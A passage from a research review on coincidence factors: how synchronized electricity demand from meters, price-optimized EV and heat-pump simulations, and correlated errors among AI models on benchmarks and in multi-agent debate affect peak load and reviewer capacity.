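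The researchers used about nine months of data to form the groups and kept them fixed for the next three months. The table gives results for ten groups, averaged over 200 repetitions, each with a random 90 percent of the customers and a fresh draw of days. The two middle columns are weighted factors for the months used to form the groups. The last column is the advantage of the sorted groups over random ones in the later months.

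| Panel | Customers | Interval | Random groups | Sorted groups | Advantage in later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12,507 | 60 min | 45% | 56% | 9.4 points |
| Australia | 6,031 | 30 min | 44% | 52% | 4.8 points |
| Switzerland | 4,944 | 15 min | 30% | 60% | 28.0 points |
| Japan | 4,172 | 30 min | 53% | 62% | 8.2 points |

In every panel, the advantage was smaller in the later months than in the months used for sorting. It fell from 7.8 points to 4.8 in Australia. Some loss is normal because a method that searches for overlap also picks up chance overlap. Here, the later months were also in a different season. Most of the advantage remained, so customers who had peaked together mostly continued to do so.

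The Swiss panel stands out because some of its groups peak overnight, probably due to timers or cheap night rates. Random groups there mix night and evening customers and have an average factor of only 30 percent, even though the members of some groups are strongly synchronized.

Grouping customers by the shape of their average day did 1.8 to 5.6 points worse than the method of Gálvez and colleagues in the later months. An average profile does not show whether two customers peak on the same days. The levels in the table cannot be compared directly with each other or with a planner's factor, because the panels use different intervals and the calculation uses each customer's daily peak, so it describes ordinary days and not the worst evening of the year.

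### What the estimates required

All of these estimates needed records of each customer at short intervals, because a monthly bill gives total energy but not when it was used. The Iowa records also show how much a longer interval could raise the coincidence factor. The average individual maximum in January was 5.1 kW over 15 minutes and 3.1 kW over two hours. The group's highest 15-minute demand was 2.2 kW per farm, about 0.42 of the average individual maximum over the same interval. If the group's demand had stayed at that level for two hours, the factor would have been about 0.7. Altman and Jebe do not report the group's two-hour peak, so 0.7 is an upper limit.

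The same January peak gives a factor of 0.42 against the farms' maximums for that month, but 0.36 against their maximums over all six months. The factor is lower over the longer period because individual customers set new maximums more readily than the group does. A short survey can also miss the group's peak. In September the farms' highest combined demand was 1.6 kW per farm, so a survey of that month alone would have underestimated the January peak by about a quarter.

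The researchers also had to know what kind of customer each meter belonged to. Fürst and colleagues took the heating type from the energy declarations that Swedish buildings must have. Wrong labels can lead to wrong load predictions, as Seppälä shows with a Finnish power line that served 11 customers. The utility had listed three of them, which used 83 percent of the line's energy, as single-shift factories. The model for that class predicted a daytime load with a summer holiday, but the measured load followed neither pattern.

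Regulators in the United States set an accuracy standard for choosing the number of meters. Under the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, utilities had to report load data, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Load Research Manual* (1980) explained how to collect it. The manual advises utilities to decide what accuracy and confidence they want before they design the sample. The federal reporting rule later narrowed, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists the utilities it still covered after a 1992 order.

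Some states have their own rules. Florida's covers every customer class that accounts for more than 1 percent of a utility's annual retail sales (Florida Public Service Commission, 2025). The sample must be large enough to estimate the class's average demand at the 12 monthly system peaks to within 10 percent of the true value at a 90 percent confidence level, meaning that about nine in ten such samples would give an estimate that close.

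The number of meters this takes depends on how much customers differ from one another. For a simple random sample, it is

n = (1.645 × s / (0.10 × m))²

where m is the average load at the hour in question, s is the standard deviation, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 90 percent confidence. With Seppälä's figures, s is 0.41 times m for the homes with timed boilers, so the sample needs about 45 meters. For the homes with saunas, s is slightly larger than m, and the sample needs about 280. The Finnish analysis had 14 or 15 records per class on average. That many would give an accuracy of about 18 percent for the boiler homes and 44 percent for the sauna homes.

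The formula assumes a random sample, but the samples often weren't random. The Finnish utilities chose which customers to record. Fürst and colleagues lost 59 of their 100 district-heated houses to faulty meters, and Gálvez and colleagues kept only customers with complete records for both periods. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that excluding many customers, or losing them during the study, can bias the results. Adding more meters does not correct this bias if the missing customers behave differently from those recorded.

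A standard for sampling error also doesn't show whether the estimate will hold next year. Of the metered studies described here, only the one by Gálvez and colleagues includes a check on later days, and they checked whether the groups stay synchronized, not whether a factor from the earlier months predicts the later peak. Fürst and colleagues could have tested such a prediction with their three years of Gothenburg data by fitting their formula to two years and checking it against the third.

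## Simulations of devices that respond to the same price

The factors from Iowa, Finland and Gothenburg describe households that shared the weather and the working day but had separate reasons for starting an appliance at a particular minute. Most of those reasons disappear when software in every household chooses the time by following the same price.

A car that comes home around 17:00, leaves at 07:30 and needs 9 kWh can charge in under an hour on an 11 kW charger. If it starts charging on arrival, the timing depends on the driver's day, and the neighbors' cars start at other times. If software minimizes the cost, the car charges in the cheapest quarter-hours of the night, which are the same for every car on the street. The software has no reason to spread the charging out, because running at half power for twice as long would move half the energy into more expensive quarter-hours. Even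 a tiny price difference is enough to make all the cars charge at the same time, and a large group overlaps just as much as a small one.

### Cars and heat pumps on a German feeder

In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated electric cars and heat pumps that respond to the same price on a rural German feeder, the low-voltage network behind one transformer. The feeder has 97 buses, the points where lines and customers connect, and serves 92 households and seven small businesses through a 250 kVA transformer. The researchers ran 913 week-long simulations in quarter-hour steps. Of these, 160 varied the season and the share of customers with electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Another 728 repeated a reference case with market prices from 208 different weeks between 2022 and 2025, and the last 25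 varied the heat pumps.

In the reference case, 30 percent of customers have a car, 30 percent have a heat pump and 30 percent have solar panels, or about 30 of each. Each car has a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger. Each heat pump draws up to 8 kW and has a heat store that lets it run two to three hours ahead of need on the coldest night. The table gives the results for a winter week under the seven strategies.

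| Strategy | How devices choose their times | Peak transformer load, % of rating | Hours above rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No cars or heat pumps | 37.9 | 0 |
| Random start | Each car has its own start time, usually within a few hours of 18:00 | 78.5 | 0 |
| Same start | Every car starts at 18:00, or on arrival if later | 137.6 | 4.25 |
| Independent cost minimization | Each device minimizes its own cost against the market price | 253.2 | 7 |
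| Cost minimization with grid fee | As above, with a fee that varies by time of day | 253.2 | 7 |
| Central cost control | One program minimizes the total cost within the transformer's limit | 102.4 | 12.75 |
| Central peak control | One program minimizes the feeder's peak | 37.9 | 0 |

The cars make the same trips and draw the same energy under every strategy that includes them, so only the timing of the load differs. Independent cost minimization produces a peak more than three times that of random start times. The transformer then carries about 633 kVA, or 253.2 percent of its rating. Thirty cars and thirty heat pumps would draw 570 kW at full power, so the load can reach 633 kVA only if nearly all of them run at once. The coincidence factor of the devices is therefore close to 1, well above the values for similar chargers in the Danish simulation, where drivers follow separate routines.

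Central peak control fits all 60 devices under the old peak by moving them into hours when households use little electricity. Central cost control loads the transformer up to the program's limit in every cheap hour, which produces the longest overload in the table. The overload is slight and occurs because the program's limit leaves out losses and the part of the current that does no useful work.

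The winter result hardly depends on the week's prices. With prices from 52 winter weeks, the peak under cost minimization stayed between 249 and 263 percent. The summer result was less consistent, and in 16 of 52 weeks the common 18:00 start produced a higher peak than cost minimization. In most of those weeks the cheapest hours came around midday, when many of the simulated cars were away at work and could not charge.

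### A fee that moved the peak

German rules allow grid operators to offer owners of controllable devices a grid fee that varies by time of day. Hein and colleagues used the fee from the town of Norderstedt, which applies from October to March and is high from 18:00 to 22:00 and low from midnight to 06:00. They added this fee to the market price and had each device minimize its total cost.

The fee did not change the peak in the winter reference week, because the cheapest market hours were already after midnight. Across the 104 weeks in which the fee applied, the weekly peak occurred in the low-fee window in 99 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee. The peak was always at least 89.8 percent of its height without the fee. The fee lowered the peak by more than one percentage point in 44 weeks and raised it by more than one point in nine.

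The fee couldn't remove the peak because every device pays the same fee at the same time. Adding it to the market price changes which hours are cheapest, but they are still the same hours for every device. Inside the six-hour window the fee is constant, so the market price alone determines which quarter-hours are cheapest, and all the devices charge then.

### Why the sizes differ

The 253 percent figure depends heavily on the heat pumps. At −3 °C, about the coldest hour in the simulated winter, a house needs 2.7 kW of heat, which takes its heat pump about 0.8 kW of electricity, but the simulated heat pumps can draw ten times that. Thirty of them draw about 23 kW when they follow the houses' needs and 240 kW when they all refill their heat stores in the same cheap quarter-hour. Giving heat pumps to another 30 percent of customers therefore raised the peak by about 110 percentage points under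 cost minimization, compared with about 10 points under the fixed start times.

Hein and colleagues chose this heat pump size as a stress case that promotes synchronization. They also varied the heat pumps' power, efficiency and storage at random, which lowered the peak by only 1 to 3 percent. That test kept the averages the same, so it shows that variety among oversized heat pumps helps little, but doesn't show how smaller ones would affect the peak. Thirty heat pumps of 3 kW could add at most 90 kW. Without heat pumps or solar panels, cost minimization still produced a peak of 143 percent, compared with 69 percent for random start times.

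The simulation has other limits. It covers one network, every car commutes on weekdays, and the software has a week of prices in advance. The random-start result comes from a single draw of start times.

Panda, Li and Tindemans (2024) found a much smaller effect in *Aggregate Peak EV Charging Demand*, which used about 300,000 real charging sessions from 2022 at more than 1,200 public charging points in the Netherlands. They kept each session's recorded arrival, departure and energy, and recalculated the charging to minimize its cost at hourly market prices. The peak in average demand per charging point was up to 16 percent higher than when cars charged at full power as soon as drivers plugged them in.

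Several differences between the studies explain the gap:

- **Cars present.** The Dutch data contain fewer than 0.7 sessions per charging point per day, so at the cheapest hour many points have no car to charge. On the German feeder, nearly every car is at home every weeknight.
- **Freedom to move.** A Dutch car can charge only between its recorded arrival and departure. The German cars can also charge ahead on a cheap night, and the heat pumps are available at all hours.
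- **The comparison.** For the German cars alone, cost minimization gave a peak 13 percent above the common 18:00 start but more than double that of random start times. Any percentage increase depends on how much the devices already overlapped.

Panda and colleagues also tested a network fee that rises with the power a charging point draws, and it lowered the peak in every case. The Norderstedt fee makes some hours cheaper for everyone, while this one makes slow charging cheaper for each car. It worked best with a flat energy price. With hourly prices, a car would still pay more to charge fast when the price difference between hours was large enough.

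Real drivers who respond to the same price also produce new peaks. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Alberta that randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 22:00 and 06:00 or between 10:00 and 14:00. Another let a central program schedule its charging, and the third carried on as before. The researchers combined the cars into sets of ten, as if each set shared a transformer. The average maximum demand of a set was 24 percent higher with the off-peak reward than in the unchanged group, and 17 percent lower with central scheduling. The 17 percent figure is less certain because 20 of the 70 centrally scheduled cars left the experiment, nine of them after a software problem disconnected them.

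### Prices that react

Hein and Panda both assume that charging does not affect the market price. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 38 simulations of price-responsive cars and found that 34 make this assumption. It is reasonable for one street, but when millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise demand and therefore the price in that hour.

Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with cars that charge and discharge to minimize cost. With prices fixed at their 2025 values, the coincidence factor rose from 0.30 to 0.66, and the feeder's peak, adjusted for the extra energy the cars use, rose by 260 percent. When Hirth let the price respond to the national load, including 9.5 million such cars, the peak rose by only 5 percent. Charging raised the price of the cheapest hours until neighboring hours cost the same, so each car charged at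 lower power for longer. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) makes the same comparison for home batteries, and finds that the peak rose by 83 percent with fixed prices and fell by 6 percent with responsive ones.

These results weaken the case that cheap hours will overload every street, but they depend on two conditions. First, the feedback works through the national market, so it helps little where cars cluster. When the national fleet was a quarter as large but the simulated street had the same number of cars, the peak rose by 78 percent. Second, households must follow the balanced schedule. In the battery study, Hirth notes that when several hours cost the same, identical batteries do equally well in any of them, and a slight price difference sends them all to the same hour. The simulations solve directly for the balanced outcome and assume that households follow it.

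A price that rises with demand can also fail to spread out demand when customers have the same preferences. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, give an example with two consumers who want to run the same appliance at the same hour. Running together costs each of them $500. If one moves to the other half of the day, that consumer pays $250 for power and bears $300 of inconvenience, while the other pays only $250. The pair would save $200, but the one who moved would be $50 worse off, so both stay. In simulations with learning software in place of consumers, the highest cost for a group of six was more than double the highest cost under a central schedule.

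### When the power comes back

Engineers knew about synchronized devices long before hourly prices. Thermostats normally switch air conditioners and heaters on and off at different times in different houses. During a long outage every house drifts away from its set temperature, so the devices all switch on together when the power returns. Bu, Dehghanpour and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration*, measured this surge with smart meters after 19 outages in the US Midwest. The load was 1.41 to 3.43 times their estimate of what it would have been without the outage. The ratio was 3.43 after an 85-minute outage at 27 °C but 2.06 after a 93-minute outage at 38.5 °C, probably because most air conditioners are already running on a very hot day, so an outage removes less diversity. Utilities can limit the surge by reconnecting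 a feeder in sections, according to *Evaluating the Magnitude and Duration of Cold Load Pick-up* (2016).

### One factor for each rule and signal

A coincidence factor holds only for the signal that devices respond to and the rule by which they choose when to run. Hirth's review of electric cars summarizes a simulation study of ten US feeders by Jones and colleagues, in which the cars all faced the same off-peak tariff and only the rule for choosing start times changed. The peak of the residential feeder rose by 20 percent when the cars started charging as soon as the cheap period began, and fell by 5 percent when software randomized their start times.

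The other simulation, by Brockmann and colleagues, used about 28,000 real charging sessions from Norway to model a fleet of cars. For 100 cars, the coincidence factor was 20 percent under a flat price. It rose to 31 percent when software moved each session to the cheapest hours, and to as much as 54 percent when drivers also chose the cheapest nights to plug in. In that last case, a larger fleet hardly reduced the factor. A planner who measured the factor under the flat price and kept using it would have allowed for little more than a third of the new peak.

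A factor should be published with its control rule, signal, population and demand interval, and planners need a new estimate when the rule or the signal changes. For AI agents, the rule is the model together with its instructions. The signal is any input that many instances read, such as a price feed or market commentary that can mislead a whole group of trading agents. A deployer who updates the model may need a new estimate even if the number of instances and their tasks stay the same.

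## Benchmark comparisons of errors across AI models

The cars on the simulated German feeder charged together because similar software responded to the same price. AI models are in a similar position when they receive the same input, as they do in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Organizations that run public leaderboards give the same questions to hundreds of models and often publish every answer, so analysts can check whether models that get a question wrong make the same mistake.

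The question comes from work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model or on shared components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) traces it to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who formalized the problem in 2021, and to Bommasani and colleagues, who measured in 2022 how often systems with shared components exclude the same people.

### Agreement among wrong answers

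The basic method takes the questions that two models both answered wrongly and measures how often they chose the same wrong option. It excludes correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two leaderboards, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and one from Stanford's HELM project.

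| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column gives the baseline, the agreement expected from independent models. HELM's questions have four options, so two wrong models choosing at random among the three incorrect options would agree a third of the time. The baseline is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the baseline, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM.

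Kim and colleagues then regressed each pair's agreement on the two models' characteristics. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, a shared company added 2.2 points. Accuracy also mattered, as it did in the trading panel of Ross and colleagues. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 points higher on HELM.

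Buyers cannot always predict which AI models will make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22 percent of HELM's questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share that their accuracies a₁ and a₂ would produce by chance:

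expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent for two models that are each right half the time. Error consistency corrects for this chance agreement, which would otherwise make accurate models look more alike. For two models of equal accuracy, error consistency equals the pairwise correlation ρ between their errors.

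Error consistency counts two wrong models as agreeing even if they chose different wrong options. It also uses only each model's top choice, so if one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and another splits it 49 to 51, they count as disagreeing even though their probabilities are almost identical.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), closes both gaps. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, the expected agreement is

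p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

CAPA is then calculated from observed and expected agreement in the same way as error consistency. For two models that give the right answer an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41. If the observed agreement is 0.60, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would.

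The researchers calculated CAPA for 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

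Numerical answers are a useful check because they don't limit models to a few options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three developers, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at 0.75 and 0.74. The average correlation of 0.77 gives the three models an effective number of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

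The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025 and Spiro ran the models in 2025, so the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95 percent confidence. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78. The filter misses questions whose outcomes were in the training data of only one or two models, but such leaks would probably lower the correlation, because only some of the models would avoid the error.

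A larger problem is that all three errors are measured against the same outcome. If three good forecasters each give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, they are all off by 0.7, though none of them made a mistake. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, while each model's errors had a variance of about 0.16. If the users' forecast already captured everything predictable and each model deviated from it independently, the shared outcomes alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.77 is higher, but much of it would arise between any forecasters who lacked the same information.

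Estimates of fixed quantities avoid this problem because the true value does not depend on chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of single answers from different models correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Unlike in the leaderboard results, errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models of the same family than between other models.

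### The objection from question difficulty

Each of these excesses is measured against a baseline of independence, and is too large if that baseline leaves out an ordinary cause of agreement. Kim and colleagues assume that a wrong model is equally likely to choose any wrong option, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some models favor certain positions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models. The largest, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on a single small model. After correcting for this preference, Ali found only a marginal excess and linked it to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

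Errors in the answer key also produce false agreement, because models that answer those questions correctly are all recorded as making the same error. This affects accurate models most. If 3 percent of a key is wrong, nearly a third of the errors recorded for a model that scores 90 percent could come from the key. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 percent.

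Question difficulty matters more than either of these. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and any model has a 90 percent chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30 percent chance on a hard one. Two models with nothing else in common are each right 60 percent of the time, so the accuracy baseline predicts they will match on 52 percent of questions. But they match on 82 percent of the easy questions and 58 percent of the hard ones, or 70 percent overall. Their error consistency is 0.18/0.48, or 0.375. The earlier formula for yes-or-no actions gives the same value for ρ.

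Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline and applied it to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. They treated each answer option as an item, which records which wrong answer a model chose. After fitting these parameters to the data, they subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, 1 or 0, and correlated the differences for every pair of models.

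When all items were assigned the same difficulty, the residuals were strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary between items, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the question difficulties are estimated from the same models' answers. A question that most of the models miss counts as hard, even if it is hard only for models trained in a similar way. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a type of statistical model, which predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. The forests work alike, but they showed no excess correlation when the baseline was fitted to them alone, because the fit treated whatever they all missed as very hard. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models of other types that disagreed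 with the forests. OpenAI's models on HELM followed the same pattern.

Much of this follows from the fitting method, which sets each question's difficulty to match the models' average success. The remainders on each question then roughly cancel out, so the average correlation between pairs of models' remainders must be about zero or slightly below, however similar the models are. The average therefore can't show what all the models have in common, and only differences between pairs are informative.

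Jo and colleagues also prove that a rich enough baseline can account for any correlation. Grouping the questions by which models answered them correctly gives at most 2ᵐ groups for m models. A baseline that assigns each model a success probability of 0 or 1 in each group reproduces the data perfectly and leaves no remaining correlation. On both leaderboards, the remaining correlations shrank toward zero as Jo and colleagues added more kinds of ability to the baseline.

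Goel and colleagues had judged that question difficulty did not explain why similarity rises with accuracy. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found that CAPA was about the same at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. This finding does not rule out the later objection, because variation in difficulty can account for much of CAPA's overall level even when CAPA is equally high on easy and hard questions.

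### Agreement that remains

The objection is weaker against differences between pairs than against the average level. When Jo and colleagues allowed each model two kinds of ability, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. These matched the models' contributors, families and development pipelines rather than accuracy or subject, such as mathematics or reading. The researchers concluded that these models share some errors because of their origins. On HELM, all the models fell along a single line that tracked accuracy, so the data could not settle whether origins matter. HELM's models came from closed developers, and Jo and colleagues suspect that the models are too similar for the test to work.

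Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected five answers per question from each of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They used a different kind of baseline, estimating how attractive each wrong answer was from the other 36 models, so that a wrong answer popular with all models did not count as a link between the two. Agreement above this baseline averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible.

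Part of that 0.14 still reflects question difficulty. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate to predict how often both will be wrong, and this prediction is too low when errors concentrate on hard questions. Differences between pairs are more informative because every pair on a benchmark is tested on the same questions. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. The text came from 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks. The excess over the baseline was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. The association was modest, but it held on all ten benchmarks after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

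*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller study, replaces the one-in-three baseline with one that preserves each model's tendency to favor certain wrong options. It reports signs that models from different providers share confident errors, but one of its main comparisons rests on only 12 questions that both models missed and is not statistically significant.

Together, these results suggest that shared origins modestly increase agreement, most of all among near-duplicate models. Most of the agreement is common to all the models, and benchmark answers alone are not enough to tell how much of it comes from questions that are hard for anyone and how much from blind spots that today's models share. Separating the two would require respondents of another kind, such as people. Spiro mentions that errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, far below the models'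 0.77, though that range comes from other studies with different questions.

### A baseline for each decision

Someone planning reviewer capacity needs to know the total overlap in requests, whatever causes it. Suppose 50 agents running different models each ask a person for help on 20 percent of inputs. If their requests are independent, about 10 agents ask on a typical input and 17 on the worst input in a hundred. If they all ask on the same difficult fifth of inputs, all 50 ask at once on each of those inputs. With a baseline that accounts for difficulty, the whole overlap would be attributed to the inputs and there would be no excess correlation, but the reviewers would still receive 50 requests.

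Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market in which 20 models rated résumés for job descriptions and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview from any of 20 firms. When the firms used the models, about 20 percent got none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. This raw figure measures how often all 20 firms reject the same applicant, not how unfair the rejections are, because some of those applicants were probably poor candidates.

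Raw joint error is also the right measure for anyone who uses several models to check one another, because a shared error affects the check in the same way whatever caused it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, which often gave them the majority. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers that it would have given.

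A researcher who wants to attribute agreement to shared training needs the adjusted figure, because the raw one also includes agreement caused by hard questions, tempting options and errors in the answer key. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing baselines from theory rather than from the data, checking whether the conclusion holds under each one, and including varied models.

For models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer about 54 percent of the time if they share a company and architecture, and about 40 percent of the time if they share neither. A deployer that added a model from a second developer would therefore remove some of the overlap, but agreement would still be about three times the random level.

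### From test answers to simultaneous actions

Leaderboards compare different models, while a deployer may run thousands of instances of one model. The correlation between copies of a model can't be inferred from its correlation with another model. Measuring it requires repeated answers from the same model under the same instructions. Leaderboards also count each model once, however many people use it, so an average over all pairs of 349 models is a poor guide to a population in which a few models handle most tasks. Most of the Hugging Face models date from 2024 or earlier. If agreement still rises with accuracy, current models may agree more than these did.

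The usual measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, also leaves out much of what a planner needs. It doesn't account for how often both are wrong, and joint errors may be rare. If each model is wrong on 20 percent of questions, a 60 percent agreement rate could mean that they give the same wrong answer on 12 percent of all questions or on almost none. The measure excludes agreement on right answers, although agents that all sell after reading a news report correctly put as much pressure on a market as agents that all sell after misreading it.

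Finally, benchmark answers have no timestamps, so benchmark data cannot be used to distinguish two agents that make the same mistake a week apart from two that make it in the same minute. Mistakes in the same minute create a queue for a reviewer, who could otherwise handle them one at a time. Benchmark answers also usually involve no action, and Tieman and Markou note that they have yet to test their measure on records of agents using tools.

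## Experiments that count independent agents in a team

Each model on a leaderboard answers a question once, so the results don't show how similarly a thousand copies of one model would behave. In 2026 several research groups gave the same question to many copies, kept some of them apart, let others read one another's answers, and estimated how many independent agents each team was equivalent to.

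### From agreement to an effective number

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of 1 to 30 copies of a language model on three tests: 724 hard multiple-choice questions, 1,017 math problems whose answers can be any number, and 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters. They repeated the tests with two other open models of 8 billion parameters each and a Qwen model of 32 billion.

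Every copy first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, each copy read its teammates' latest answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own previous answer. In a control condition, it read answers that copies had given to other questions.

The researchers calculated an effective number from the answers in two ways. In one, they marked each copy right or wrong, calculated the correlation between copies, and applied the formula for the effective number. Their main measure uses only how the answers are distributed, without the answer key. If a share p of the team gives an answer, the entropy H is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all answers, and the effective number is 2 to the power H. Thirty agents count as 1 if they all give the same answer, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and about 1.3 if they split 28 to 2.

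The table shows the results for thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B after the final revision. The fourth column is derived from the reported correlations between right and wrong answers.

| Test and condition | Pairs that agree | Effective number, from the spread of answers | Effective number, from right or wrong | Questions on which all 30 gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, debate | 94% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 30% |
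| Multiple choice, self-correction | 90% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 24% |
| Multiple choice, unrelated text | 84% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Mathematics, debate | 78% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 26% |
| Mathematics, self-correction | 42% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 3% |
| Mathematics, unrelated text | 41% | 6.4 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Science, debate | 93% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 48% |
| Science, self-correction | 87% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35% |
| Science, unrelated text | 70% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 11% |

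Before debating, two copies gave the same answer to a hard multiple-choice question about 97 percent of the time, so debate had almost no disagreement to remove. On the mathematics problems, only 51 percent of pairs agreed at first. Debate raised this to 78 percent and left the team equivalent to 1.8 independent agents, compared with about 6 for the teams that revised without reading their teammates' answers.

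The extra agreement did not make the teams more accurate. On each test, debating teams of thirty scored within 2 percentage points of self-correcting ones. But on the mathematics problems, debate raised the share of questions on which the whole team gave the same wrong answer from 3 to 26 percent. Two teams with the same error rate can therefore create very different amounts of work for the people who correct the errors.

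The larger Qwen model produced even less variety. Thirty debating copies of it were worth 1.0 on both multiple-choice tests and 1.2 on mathematics.

### Agreement on right answers

The main measure treats a team that is unanimously right as one agent. If thirty fully independent agents each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly, most of them will agree on most questions, and their effective number will be about 1.5. With four answer options, the measure also cannot exceed 4, even for thirty agents guessing at random.

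This flaw has little effect on the result for hard multiple-choice questions. A single copy was right only 56 percent of the time, and independent agents of that accuracy would agree about 37 percent of the time, whereas the copies agreed 97 percent of the time. The flaw matters more for Bertalanič and Fortuna's claim that stronger models form more redundant teams. Their evidence includes Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers and was right 87 percent of the time alone. Five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 independent agents, but an effective number calculated from answers falls toward 1 as accuracy rises, even if the few remaining errors are independent.

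On the mathematics problems, the measure instead overstates the number of independent agents. Two copies that answer 41 and 57 when the answer is 60 count as different, though both are wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that scattered wrong answers inflate the figure. When answers are classed only as right or wrong, the self-correcting team's count falls from 6.1 independent agents to about 1.4.

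As with the benchmark comparisons, the right measure depends on the decision. The correlation between errors matters for a majority vote, while the load on a review queue also depends on how often agents agree on correct answers.

### Independent for one question, correlated across many

Bertalanič and Fortuna write that copies sampled separately have zero correlation by construction, and that communication introduces correlation. Their copies agreed 97 percent of the time before they communicated, but both statements can hold because they describe different comparisons.

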